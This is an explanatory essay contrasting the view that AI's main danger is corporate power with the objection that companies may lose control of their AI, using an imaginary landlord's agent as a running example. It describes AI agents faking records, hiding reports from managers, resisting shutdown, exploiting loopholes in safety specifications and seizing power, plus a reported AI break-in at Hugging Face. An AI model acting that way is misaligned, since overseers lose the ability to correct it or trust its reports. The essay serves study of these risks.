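# The objection that the corporate-power view of AI risk assumes companies stay in control of their AI

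## The claim that AI's main danger is corporate power

The corporate-power frame is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous mainly because it gives more power to the companies and institutions that own and use it. People who hold this view include a science fiction writer, a former Google employee, antitrust campaigners and journalists. They fear that firms will use AI to watch their workers, push down wages, charge each customer a different price and turn people away from homes and jobs, and that nobody outside the firms will have the means to object. AI safety researchers have a different fear, that AI systems may one day act against everyone's wishes, including their owners'. They object that the corporate-power frame assumes companies will stay in control of their AI.

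An imaginary landlord can illustrate the terms used in this dispute. Suppose a company with forty thousand flats buys a program that scores applicants for tenancy. The firm that trained the program is its developer, and the landlord that uses it is its deployer, though one company may be both. The program is a tool as long as it only produces a score when a clerk asks for one. It becomes an agent once the landlord gives it a goal, such as keeping the flats full, and lets it pursue that goal by placing advertisements, answering letters, choosing tenants and changing rents without anyone approving each step.

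Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or deployer intended. An agent that makes a landlord's flats look full by entering invented tenants in the records is misaligned, because the landlord wanted rent. Oversight is people's ability to tell what the system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct or stop it. A landlord who notices the invented tenants and corrects the agent still has oversight. Loss of control means that the people in charge can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

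### Fears of AI as fears of capitalism

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) began with a story that Elon Musk had told a journalist about an AI built to pick strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it decides that the best way to maximize its output is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. It bears no malice, and human extinction is a side effect. Chiang argued that many technologists take such stories seriously because they already work in organisations that behave this way. In his view, a technology start-up also pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, hopes to grow exponentially and would gladly destroy its competitors to gain a monopoly.

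Chiang argued that the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's present course is a good idea. Most adults can do this, and he had once found it odd that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity could not. He then realized that corporations lack insight too. He granted that "Corporations don't operate autonomously" and that the people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight. But he argued that capitalism does not reward them for using it and requires them to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. He also saw little control from outside, because governments regulated the internet so little. He therefore found it ironic that technologists wanted to align the goals of future machines with human goals when society had done nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good.

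Chiang thought that fears of superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) were "probably genuine", and he took them as evidence about the people who held them. He himself worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. Google's AI research division troubled him less than the fact that hardly anyone can run a business online without Google's services. In a later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply published within a month of his 2017 essay, objected that a resemblance between corporations and a future machine is no reason to think the machine will never exist.

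In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, Chiang offered a second comparison, likening AI to a management consultant. According to a summary by the technology news site Fudzilla, he argued that managers who want to dismiss staff can hire firms like McKinsey and then feel less responsible because the consultants advised it. In his account, AI provides the same service for less money, letting a company cut jobs and say it is only following the AI's recommendation. The first essay compared corporations to the AI that people fear, whereas in this one the AI works for the corporation, which chooses the task and keeps the benefit.

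### Concentrated data and computing power

Chiang wrote about the industry from outside. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the messaging service Signal, spent thirteen years at Google and co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In her version of the frame, set out in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came primarily from data and computing power rather than fundamental scientific breakthroughs, and that a few large technology companies had both in quantities nobody else could match.

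The companies had gathered these resources in an earlier business, recording what people do online and using those records to sell advertisements. This is why Whittaker described AI as a way of "marketing the derivatives of mass surveillance" in the speech that *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024) reprints. She said that only a handful of firms in the United States and China can create and deploy large-scale AI from start to finish, and that everyone else licenses infrastructure. She told TIME that presenting such technology as "intelligence" lets these firms enter any market they want.

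If Whittaker is right, AI of the present kind requires corporate power, so better behavior by companies would not solve the problem. A hospital, school or landlord that comes to rely on AI also comes to rely on the firms that supply it, and society thereby, in Whittaker's words, "cedes inordinate power over our lives and institutions to a handful of tech firms". Myers West pointed out in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that the same firms also have a large say in what counts as progress, because they shape researchers' careers and decide which results carry prestige.

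*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute with contributions from Whittaker and many others, extended the argument from the makers of AI to its users. Among the makers, it observed that two years of excitement about new challengers had barely changed which companies were important, and that the challengers relied on the giants, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google backing its rival Anthropic.

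Their account of the users draws on more than a decade of experience, much of it with older automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice. Introducing such a system, they wrote, "concentrates power among the deployers of the tech" and leaves the people it is used on less secure and less able to contest the result. Those people often do not know the system exists, and when they do, they cannot opt out or see how it reached its result. Brennan and colleagues summarized this as "used on us, not by us". One example they gave was pricing software that collects data on individual shoppers to set a separate price for each. At work, they argued, employers who adopt "productivity" tools make jobs more routine and more closely watched, and the gains go to the companies while wages suffer.

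This argument is strong largely because it needs no forecast of how capable AI will become. Brennan and colleagues held that the damage occurs "whether or not the technology even works well", and added that it often does not. An applicant can lose a flat because of an accurate score or a worthless one, and either way the landlord has gained a means of refusal that the applicant cannot argue with. The argument also leads to familiar remedies: unions that bargain over the use of AI at work, firm legal limits on the most harmful uses, and the break-up of the largest companies.

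### Restatements in autumn 2026

In the late summer of 2026, public attention was on the rival fear that AI itself would take over. In July, agents that OpenAI had built broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 9 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) described an ordinary meeting between a member of Congress and her constituents in suburban New Jersey, where Barrett's neighbours asked about machines that improve themselves and take over the world. People who see corporate power as AI's main danger responded within days.

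The antitrust writer Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, noted that executives were spreading alarm about their own products while Anthropic prepared to sell its shares to the public. He wrote that AI's capabilities are improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently", but he disputed who should govern the technology. The editors of The Lever, who republished the essay, summarized its central complaint as being that the companies building these systems still ask to set the rules for them. The journalist David Sirota (2026) also adopted Stoller's remedy, arguing that lawmakers could limit AI's risks through liability laws, which make a firm pay for the harm it causes, as they have done with earlier technologies. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the press's interest in doomsday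 hid something deadlier, the collapse of the American agencies that are supposed to regulate companies in the public interest.

Other writers attacked the language of the alarm. An essayist in The Contrarian borrowed the term "accountability sink" from the writer Dan Davies, for a device that lets people pass the blame along until it disappears. The essayist argued that superintelligence is the ultimate accountability sink, because talking about what AI might decide to do takes time away from discussing what its makers are choosing to do now. In the essayist's view, OpenAI should have admitted after the Hugging Face break-in that it had made a weapon and committed a crime with it, but it instead presented itself as the discoverer of a mysterious and powerful creature. The essayist also repeated Chiang's old comparison, describing the pursuit of shareholder value as an artificial intelligence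 that people built long ago and that has since acquired a life of its own.

Ahmadzai (2026) argued in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, published in Foreign Policy In Focus, that talk of AI "going rogue" is the latest version of an old way to shield corporations from blame. Governments once treated the East India Company as a legal person, and nineteenth-century American courts gave corporations constitutional rights. He argued that AI companies now do something similar when they attribute deception and strategic intent to what he regarded as advanced software. In his view, this draws attention away from the human failures behind an accident, including flawed protocols, overambitious goals, unchecked competition and weak regulation.

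### Three separate claims

These writers make at least three different claims, and a reader can accept one and reject another. The landlord's program shows how the claims differ.

Suppose the program turns down a nurse with a spotless record. She asks why, and the clerk says the system decided. According to the *responsibility claim*, people and companies, not machines, must answer for the harm AI does. The landlord, or perhaps the developer, therefore owes the nurse an explanation and a remedy, even if nobody meant to turn her away. This is a claim about blame and law. Chiang's essay on consultants depends on it, as do the articles by Ahmadzai and the essayist in The Contrarian. Stoller's appeal to liability would give it legal force. Barrett made the same claim against the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who he thinks talk about the danger of their own products as if they were bystanders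 waiting for someone else to prevent it.

The *priority claim* is that harms from corporate power deserve attention before loss of control. On this view, a legislature with time for only one AI law this year should regulate the screening of tenants rather than try to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. Brennan and colleagues made the claim when they complained of time lost on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds", and Bode made it on behalf of the regulators. Chiang made it in 2017, when he ranked the dominance of three companies as a greater concern than any machine that might become conscious. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, a blog post summarising an interview she gave to Slate, reports that her reasons concern who suffers. She contrasted the harm that marginalised people already suffer with a harm that might one day reach the very powerful.

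The *prediction claim* is that AI will continue to serve the aims of those who deploy it. If the landlord replaces the scoring program with an agent that chooses tenants, sets rents and files evictions, and then replaces that agent every year with a more capable one, the prediction claim implies that each new agent will do more of what the landlord wants and that the tenants will suffer because of it. Unlike the other two claims, this one is about how machines will behave, so no theory of blame or of political urgency can establish it.

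Few of these writers state the prediction claim outright. Brennan and colleagues came closest in a remark about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, their term for a system that could work across a wide range of domains. They wrote of the companies "in whose hands power would be further concentrated if AGI ever were achieved". They doubted that AGI was near, but their remark assumed that companies would control it if it arrived. Chiang's comparison of AI to a consultant has the same implication, since a consultant works for the client. Chiang was also confident because he did not expect superintelligence at all. He told Perrigo, who profiled him for TIME, that it was "jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that would really happen. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, another piece from the autumn of 2026, placed the core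 threat to human existence in the spread of "non-autonomous systems", a phrase that excludes machines acting on their own.

Without any assurance that companies would stay in control of their AI, Stoller and Sirota argued that companies are responsible for it. Sirota said his purpose was "to stop AI from getting out of control in the future", and he named political corruption as the most likely obstacle.

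## The objection that companies can lose control too

The objection that AI safety researchers raise against the corporate-power frame targets the prediction claim, that AI will continue to serve the aims of those who deploy it. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will go on serving its deployers' aims only if their wishes go on determining what it does.
2. AI systems are likely to become so capable that their developers can no longer oversee them.
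3. A system that nobody can oversee may act against its deployer's wishes.
4. Companies will give such systems real authority anyway.
5. Companies can therefore lose control of their AI, and the corporate-power frame leaves out a serious danger.

Suppose the landlord's AI agent improves every year, until the staff can no longer tell a clever decision about rents or repairs from a harmful one. By then the agent may be pursuing a slightly different goal from the landlord's, such as high occupancy. The landlord still lets it sign leases and move money, because rival landlords let their agents do the same, and eventually finds that nobody in the company can correct the agent or run the flats without it.

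These premises need different kinds of support. It is almost true by definition that AI serves its deployers only while their wishes determine what it does. A landlord might still profit from an agent that answered to nobody, but only by luck, and critics of corporate power do not think that firms profit from AI by luck. The premise that systems will outgrow oversight is a forecast about how fast AI will improve compared with people's means of checking it. What an unchecked system would do depends on how machines learn, and experiments can answer part of that question. This premise is easy to grant because it says only "may", which allows for a system that nobody can check but that is still obedient. Whether companies will hand over authority depends on managers, investors and competition, which critics of corporate power know more about than most AI researchers do.

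The conclusion also includes the judgement that the danger is serious, which none of the premises establishes. For example, a landlord that loses control of its letting agent may hurt only its own shareholders.

### Who has made the objection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He attacked Chiang's reason for ignoring the premises but did not argue for the premises themselves. He agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines would resemble each other, since both pursue one measure of success and neglect much else that people value. But he pointed out that a fusion power plant would also resemble a star, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. Chiang had suggested that Silicon Valley's billionaires saw their own ruthlessness in the machines they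 feared. Alexander replied that the theory came from other people, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that one could as easily dismiss global warming because Hollywood celebrities worry about it.

When a reader complained that the post gave no reason to expect a dangerous machine, Alexander answered that he would respond to an argument about the machines if Chiang made one. Other readers thought he had misread Chiang's essay, which they took to be about capitalism. If they were right, Chiang's comparison gives no reason to expect companies either to keep control of their AI or to lose it.

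In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave reasons to expect that machines would act against people's wishes. In what he called the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell argued that the objective will leave something out, because nobody can specify everything that people care about. He also argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it has no instinct for survival, because it cannot reach its objective once it is off.

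The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell granted that it might well understand, but replied that this would not change what the machine does if its objective leaves that trouble out. Alexander had made a similar point about Facebook, whose staff know that people value friendships offline but have no incentive to act on it.

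Russell was arguing with AI researchers who thought the risk negligible, and he complained that they had never explained why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control. A critic of corporate power can avoid having to explain this by claiming only that companies will probably stay in control, though even that claim needs some argument. Russell accepted Chiang's comparison between corporations and AI but drew a different lesson from it. In remarks printed in the NZ Herald, he described the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that people had set up to maximise profit, and said it had outwitted the rest of the human race. On this view, the corporation is an early case of people losing control of something they made.

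Russell's article did not explain why a company that wants to stay in control would fail to build safe AI, but Yoshua Bengio (2024) addressed that question in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, pointed out that profit and safety often conflict, as they did for the makers of the drug thalidomide. He added that developers who know little about a future risk can easily persuade themselves they will find a solution in time.

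Bengio also explained how a system could defeat its owner's instructions while obeying them. Suppose a company gives a system a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which describes in ordinary language what the system must not do. If the system can reach G without violating S on any reading, there is no problem. If G and S conflict, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find actions that respect the letter of S but violate its spirit. Teams of lawyers do this when they maximise a client's profit within the law. Legislators can close each loophole after a corporation has used it, but Bengio doubted that people would get many such chances with a system cleverer than the best legal team.

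Bengio's comparison applies to critics of corporate power as much as to their opponents. An agent that is good at finding loopholes can help a landlord get around housing law, but it can also use that skill to get around the landlord's own instructions. A company that pays for an agent that can exploit loopholes in the law may therefore get one that also exploits loopholes in the company's instructions.

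Six months before Bengio's essay, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) raised the objection in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He contributed mainly to the premise about authority, since he expected market pressure to make companies hand more and more power to AI as it improved. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told him that a perfectly efficient market would end up without people, because people are inefficient at making money. Lovely also compared unplugging a dangerous system to unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. He expected it to be difficult because a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

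Lovely also described how OpenAI's board, which owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft and most of the staff helped him return within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Later reporting attributed the dismissal more to mistrust of Altman than to immediate worry about safety. The episode still suggests that people whose job is to restrain a company may fail when a lot of money is at stake, even before the company has an AI that resists them.

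Most of Lovely's evidence was about companies being reckless, which his readers already believed. He had less evidence that AI would escape human control, and he reported that Myers West and two computer scientists had seen no convincing evidence that AI was becoming more autonomous. That was in 2023, and their view has been harder to defend since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But Lovely recognized that his readers could accept the objection without giving up their politics. In his newsletter post *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he wrote that left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, and that he does not find this reassuring.

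### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Alexander, Russell, Bengio and Lovely all support the modest conclusion that the corporate-power frame is incomplete. Someone who accepts it can still believe everything Brennan and colleagues wrote about landlords and employers, and add the danger that companies lose control of their AI.

The strong conclusion is that it does not matter which company builds the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear of superintelligence, and his colleague Nate Soares put this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had earlier told Lovely that AI was like a machine that prints gold until it sets fire to the atmosphere. Its owner grows richer and more powerful, as critics of corporate power expect, until the fire kills everyone, including the owner. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an international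 treaty to put AI hardware into a few supervised data centres, so that nobody, including governments, could build a superintelligence.

The two conclusions lead to different policies. Someone who accepts the weak conclusion can support both safety rules and breaking up the largest technology companies. If the strong conclusion is right, breaking them up would do nothing about the main danger, and could make it worse by creating more firms that might build the fatal system.

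The strong conclusion also needs much stronger premises than that companies can lose control. It requires that every company that builds a superintelligence loses control of it, however careful the company is, and that the consequences reach everybody. If one developer had found a reliable way to oversee its systems and its rivals had not, it would matter a great deal which of them built a superintelligence first.

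Bengio's position lies between the two. He wrote that if humanity loses to an uncontrolled superintelligence, it will not matter which political system anyone prefers, because "We all lose." But he did not hold that every builder must lose control. He wanted governments to make AI companies put independent scientists and members of the public on their boards, which would be pointless if no company could do better than another. Ownership would matter even more if somebody did learn to control a superintelligence because, as he warned, the world would still lack institutions to stop a single corporation from abusing it.

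The strong conclusion also faces a difficulty because some people would welcome AI taking control. Lovely's essay opens with Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". Bengio thought the simplest way for an AI to acquire a goal of self-preservation was for such a person to give it one. If that person ran a company, the company might get exactly the AI its leader wanted. The resulting disaster would be an abuse of corporate power, and who had built the system would matter very much.

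### From powerful AI to powerless people

Both conclusions assume that when AI systems gain power, people in general lose it. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, tested this assumption in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He accepted for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asked what would follow for people.

Bales began by distinguishing two meanings of "power". *Power-to* is the capacity to do many things, and money and technology both provide it. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power over others, which Bales called domination, always has a victim, but people can gain power-to without victimizing anyone. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while leaving everyone else healthier and better able to live as they please. The usual reason for expecting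 AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect it to seek power-to. Anyone who concludes directly from this that people must lose power has confused the two meanings.

Bales then found two better arguments. An AI system might acquire power over people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. Or it might take resources that people need, without giving orders to anyone. Besides domination, he considered two other harms. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food and shelter, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of its say in how civilisation develops. An agent that threatened to evict tenants unless they worked for it would dominate them. An agent that bought up a city's housing and turned it into data centres would incapacitate them. If such agents came to decide how every city grew, they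 would disenfranchise landlords as well as tenants.

How much people would lose depends largely on how broad the system's goals are. Bales gave the example of a stock-trading system. If its goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute, it has little reason to take over anything. But a system that aims to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, could find a use for every resource on Earth.

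The argument from power over people depends on two further conditions. The first is that the AI's strength falls in what Bales called a "Goldilocks zone", where it has both the means and a motive to overpower people. A weaker AI could not overpower anyone, while a much stronger one would have no use for human labour and no reason to fear human resistance. Bales left open whether such a zone exists. The second condition is that, even within the zone, force works better than trade. People might fight back with AI systems of their own, so hiring them could be cheaper and safer than coercing them. The argument from resources needs neither condition, because a system can use up what people need whether or not they are useful or dangerous to it.

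Bales ended with ten claims that bear on whether people would be radically disempowered. Several match premises of the objection, including that people will lack adequate control over AI systems' goals and will voluntarily give the systems substantial power. He granted that the case is fairly strong if one assumes, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom do, that machines will be vastly superior and have unbounded goals. But he found the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, judged the matter "unsettled", and was inclined to doubt that a takeover would happen.

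This is a serious problem for the strong conclusion, which depends on nearly everything Yudkowsky and Bostrom assume. The weak conclusion requires only a real possibility of grave harm, which Bales left open. He also noted that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing control of one, which is a reason not to treat every loss of control as a harm. Likewise, tenants might be better off if their landlord lost control of an agent that had been raising their rents.

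Bales set aside the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals might together take what people need, and thought it would require a paper of its own. This possibility matters especially for companies, because an economy in which thousands of firms each deploy agents to trade, hire and let flats looks more like this scenario than like one with a single AI system that has unlimited goals.

### Which of the critics' claims the objection reaches

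If the argument is sound, the prediction claim fails as a general rule about AI, though it may describe present systems well. The landlord's scoring program serves the landlord, but that does not mean every more capable successor will.

The priority claim ranks harms from corporate power above loss of control, so the objection affects it only through the probability of losing control. A legislature with time for one AI law must consider how likely loss of control is, how bad it would be and how much a law passed now could reduce the risk. Bengio cited a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 per cent. He thought this far too high to ignore, though he admitted that such figures should not determine policy on their own. Russell replied to those who think the danger too remote that when to start depends on how long the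 preparations take. He gave the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, and said nobody would wait until 2068 to work on a solution.

These arguments show that the legislature should not dismiss loss of control, but they do not show that it should deal with that risk first. The tenants' losses are certain, while the 5 per cent figure summarises expert intuitions. Whittaker's contrast between harm to the marginalised and harm to the powerful is less convincing, because if Bengio is right that everyone would lose, the tenants would lose along with the landlord. Bengio also questioned whether the legislature has to choose. He pointed out that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labourers, and both groups of AI critics want governments to regulate the same companies.

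The objection does not refute the claim that companies are responsible for what their AI does. A driver who loses control of a lorry is still responsible for the crash, especially if he knew the brakes were bad. The objection assumes that companies will give real authority to systems they cannot oversee, but that is a choice people make, usually for money. Cotra told Lovely that she thought of the fear of extinction as "a very anti-industry belief", because if companies are building something that will kill everyone, the law should restrict them very severely.

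## What it means for a company to control an AI system

Critics of corporate power who say that a company controls its AI usually mean that it owns the system, decides what to use it for and keeps the profit. Safety researchers who warn that the company could lose control mean that its staff might try to correct or stop the system and fail. A company could have control in the first sense and lack it in the second if its system was profitable but nobody there could correct it.

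### Five kinds of control

The landlord with forty thousand flats can have at least five kinds of control over its letting agent. It has *legal ownership* if it owns the agent, or a licence to use it, and the rents go into its account. It has the *power to switch off* the agent if its staff can halt the agent and the agent stays halted. It has the *power to direct* the agent if a new instruction, such as an order to freeze rents over the winter, changes what the agent does. It has the *ability to understand and judge* the agent's actions if its staff can find out what the agent has done and tell whether they approve. And it has *control over results* if it gets the occupied flats and paid rent it wanted.

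The prediction claim is that AI will in fact go on serving those who deploy it. Its defenders tend to infer this from ownership, reasoning that an agent's work will benefit the landlord who owns it. The inference is usually sound for a scoring program, because the landlord can also switch the program off, direct it and judge what it produces. These three abilities make up oversight, and a landlord could lose all of them while still legally owning the AI.

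Two organisations can also share control of one system and come into conflict over it. In 2026 Anthropic refused a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained about depending on a "provider who wants to insert their policy preferences" into an operation, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). The AI remained under human control, but the developer and the deployer disagreed about which of them could direct it, and each thought the other had too much control.

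Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complained that even long discussions of losing control rarely define it. They defined control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Power over things is not enough, they argued, because a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

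On this account, control has four requirements. Someone must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The means of intervening must be varied enough to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with those of the whole. The landlord's control could fail on any of these. For example, its screens might show tenants in empty flats, or its managers might only be able to approve or reject rents for the whole country when each building has a different problem.

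Chin and colleagues concluded that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an agent that scrambles a landlord's tenancy records leaves the landlord unable to collect rent but gains no power itself. They added that such losses have long existed and that AI far below superintelligence can cause them.

If control means reliably getting what one wants, the objection to the corporate-power view is easier to establish but less alarming. A landlord that misjudges the housing market has lost some control in this sense, and explaining that doesn't require a new theory of AI. The objection is stronger under a narrower definition, where losing control means the landlord's staff can no longer correct or stop its AI agent.

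### Cars, dogs, employees and governments

Ordinary cases show which of these abilities matter. A driver whose brakes have failed on a hill owns the car, understands exactly what is wrong, and can still steer and turn off the engine. But the driver cannot stop, and that alone may be enough to kill someone.

The owner of a guard dog does not fully understand the dog and cannot explain to it what a burglar is, yet most people would say he controls it if it comes when he calls. Control therefore does not require a full understanding of the thing controlled. The owner is confident because people have long experience with dogs and because he knows that a few adults can overpower one. If breeders produced a larger and cleverer kind of dog every year, that experience would be a poorer guide.

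An employee who knows more than the boss is harder to judge. A corporate landlord cannot check its structural engineer's calculations, but it can rely on a second engineer's opinion and on the first engineer's own interest in avoiding a balcony collapse that would end his career.

An investor has a similar problem with a fund manager. The investor can withdraw the money at any time, as a company can switch off an AI system, but the right to stop something is of little use to a person who cannot tell when to use it. Five years of good returns may come from skill, luck or a hidden risk, and by the time losses reveal the risk, it is too late to withdraw.

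A company may be able to switch off an AI system and still be unable to do without it. If a landlord had dismissed its letting staff, for example, it could switch off its AI agent but would have nobody to let its properties. Similarly, a government minister may know that a department is failing and still be unable to close it, because millions of people would lose their pensions the next morning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that people have lost control if they have it in name but cannot exercise it in practice.

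### Control can fail without intent

The car in these examples has no intentions. People lose control of software too, so a company could lose control of its AI even if some critics, such as Ahmadzai, are right that AI is no more than advanced software.

In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Knight owned the software and had the right to shut it down, but its engineers did not know what was wrong. Regulators later found that one attempted repair, which removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, made the losses worse. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen found the disaster not very surprising, because firms that trade in fractions of a second cannot involve many people in each decision,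 which makes it hard for anyone to find a problem and step in before the losses mount.

Unlike Knight's software, an AI agent might act to prevent its own repair, and it would not need to be conscious to do so. A chess program blocks its opponent's plans because it searches for winning moves, and some of those moves block the opponent. An agent that searches for ways to keep flats full could likewise choose plans that keep certain reports from a manager, because those plans work better. A reader can therefore agree with the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who objects to calling AI agents reckless, and still expect some of them to be difficult to correct.

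### Aguirre's argument that AI would absorb power

The most direct challenge to the idea that AI gives power to its owners came from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argued that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "less and less bestow power" on people and will absorb power from them. Aguirre expected that the first company to build a superintelligence would control it only briefly, if at all, so being first would determine only who released it.

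Aguirre required five things for what he called meaningful human control:

- **Comprehensibility:** the landlord's staff can understand what the agent is doing.
- **Goal modification:** they can change its aim, for example from full flats to satisfied tenants.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can forbid some actions outright, such as entering invented tenants.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse a particular eviction.
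- **Emergency shutdown:** they can stop the agent altogether.

The five requirements for control don't include legal ownership or good results. A company could meet all of them and use its AI to do terrible things, as critics of corporate power expect. It could also keep collecting the profits for years without meeting any of them.

Comprehensibility is the requirement most open to dispute, since the owner of the guard dog does not meet it. RISE, a Swedish research institute, argued from experience with AI agents that control means having "signals good enough to act on", not access to every detail of what the agents do. By this standard, the landlord need not read every letter its agent writes if an alarm reliably sounds when the agent breaks housing law. But the signals have to be accurate, and if the agent invents tenants, its own records will falsely reassure the landlord.

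Emergency shutdown also requires more than a switch. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) mathematically defined shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility that requires an agent to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They proved that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. The condition on influence is essential because a switch does not help if the agent can talk the overseer out of using it.

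Aguirre gave three arguments that this kind of control over a superintelligence is practically unattainable. The first is that control is inherently adversarial, putting people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that they will lose this conflict no matter what constraints are in place at the start.

This argument assumes that the system has something to gain from resisting. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that a deliberate takeover would require an AI to choose a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to a takeover, and to judge that it has a realistic chance of success. An AI that wanted only what its owner wanted would have no reason to try. The system's starting constraints also matter, since even the best chess program will lose to a beginner if it starts with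 only a king. The argument is therefore strong when applied to a misaligned system with plenty of resources and much weaker when applied to other systems.

The second argument applies even if alignment is perfect. Aguirre compared people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the office. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that the staff mean well but cannot wait weeks for every answer, so they find ways around the executive until the company more or less runs itself. He found this "quite persuasive".

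This argument is the most useful of the three for thinking about companies, because the executive loses control without a rebellion. But it is less clear what the executive has lost. If the staff really want what the executive wants, the executive still gets good results and has given up only the power to direct the staff. Many people accept a similar arrangement with an honest fund manager. The danger is that the executive could not tell if the staff's aims began to differ, and would struggle to change course after deciding they wanted something else.

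Slow supervisors sometimes manage fast organisations. A company's board may meet only a few times a year, and it relies on auditors, managers and courts to catch problems between meetings. People in charge of a very fast AI would need checks that work at the AI's speed, and those checks would probably have to be AI systems too.

Aguirre's third argument is that races between companies, economic pressure to delegate to AI systems, and the possibility that those systems will spread on their own all undermine careful control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had argued similarly that imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and that competition may make them attractive to use anyway.

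Yet competition can also make companies cautious. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that an AI system is less useful to an employer who cannot trust it. Slight misalignment makes its work less valuable, and even a perfectly aligned system is risky to use if the employer cannot verify that it is aligned. A landlord might therefore keep its human accountants even after an AI system could do their work for less money.

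The third argument also shows only that companies are likely to neglect control, and laws could change that. Aguirre granted that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if engineers used systems they had mathematically proved safe and expanded those systems' abilities gradually. He thought this would require the industry to reverse its priorities almost completely.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental problem was the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system went rogue. Nielsen and Aguirre could both be right about different periods. A company might gain enormous power from its AI for ten years and then lose the ability to direct it. Aguirre was worried about the earlier period too. His previous essay, *Keep the Future Human*, listed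 among the dangers of AI that a handful of giant companies would absorb much of society's economic activity.

### Keeping AI as a tool

If agents are hard to control, companies could choose not to build them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route picks another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anybody, because it does not try to bring anything about.

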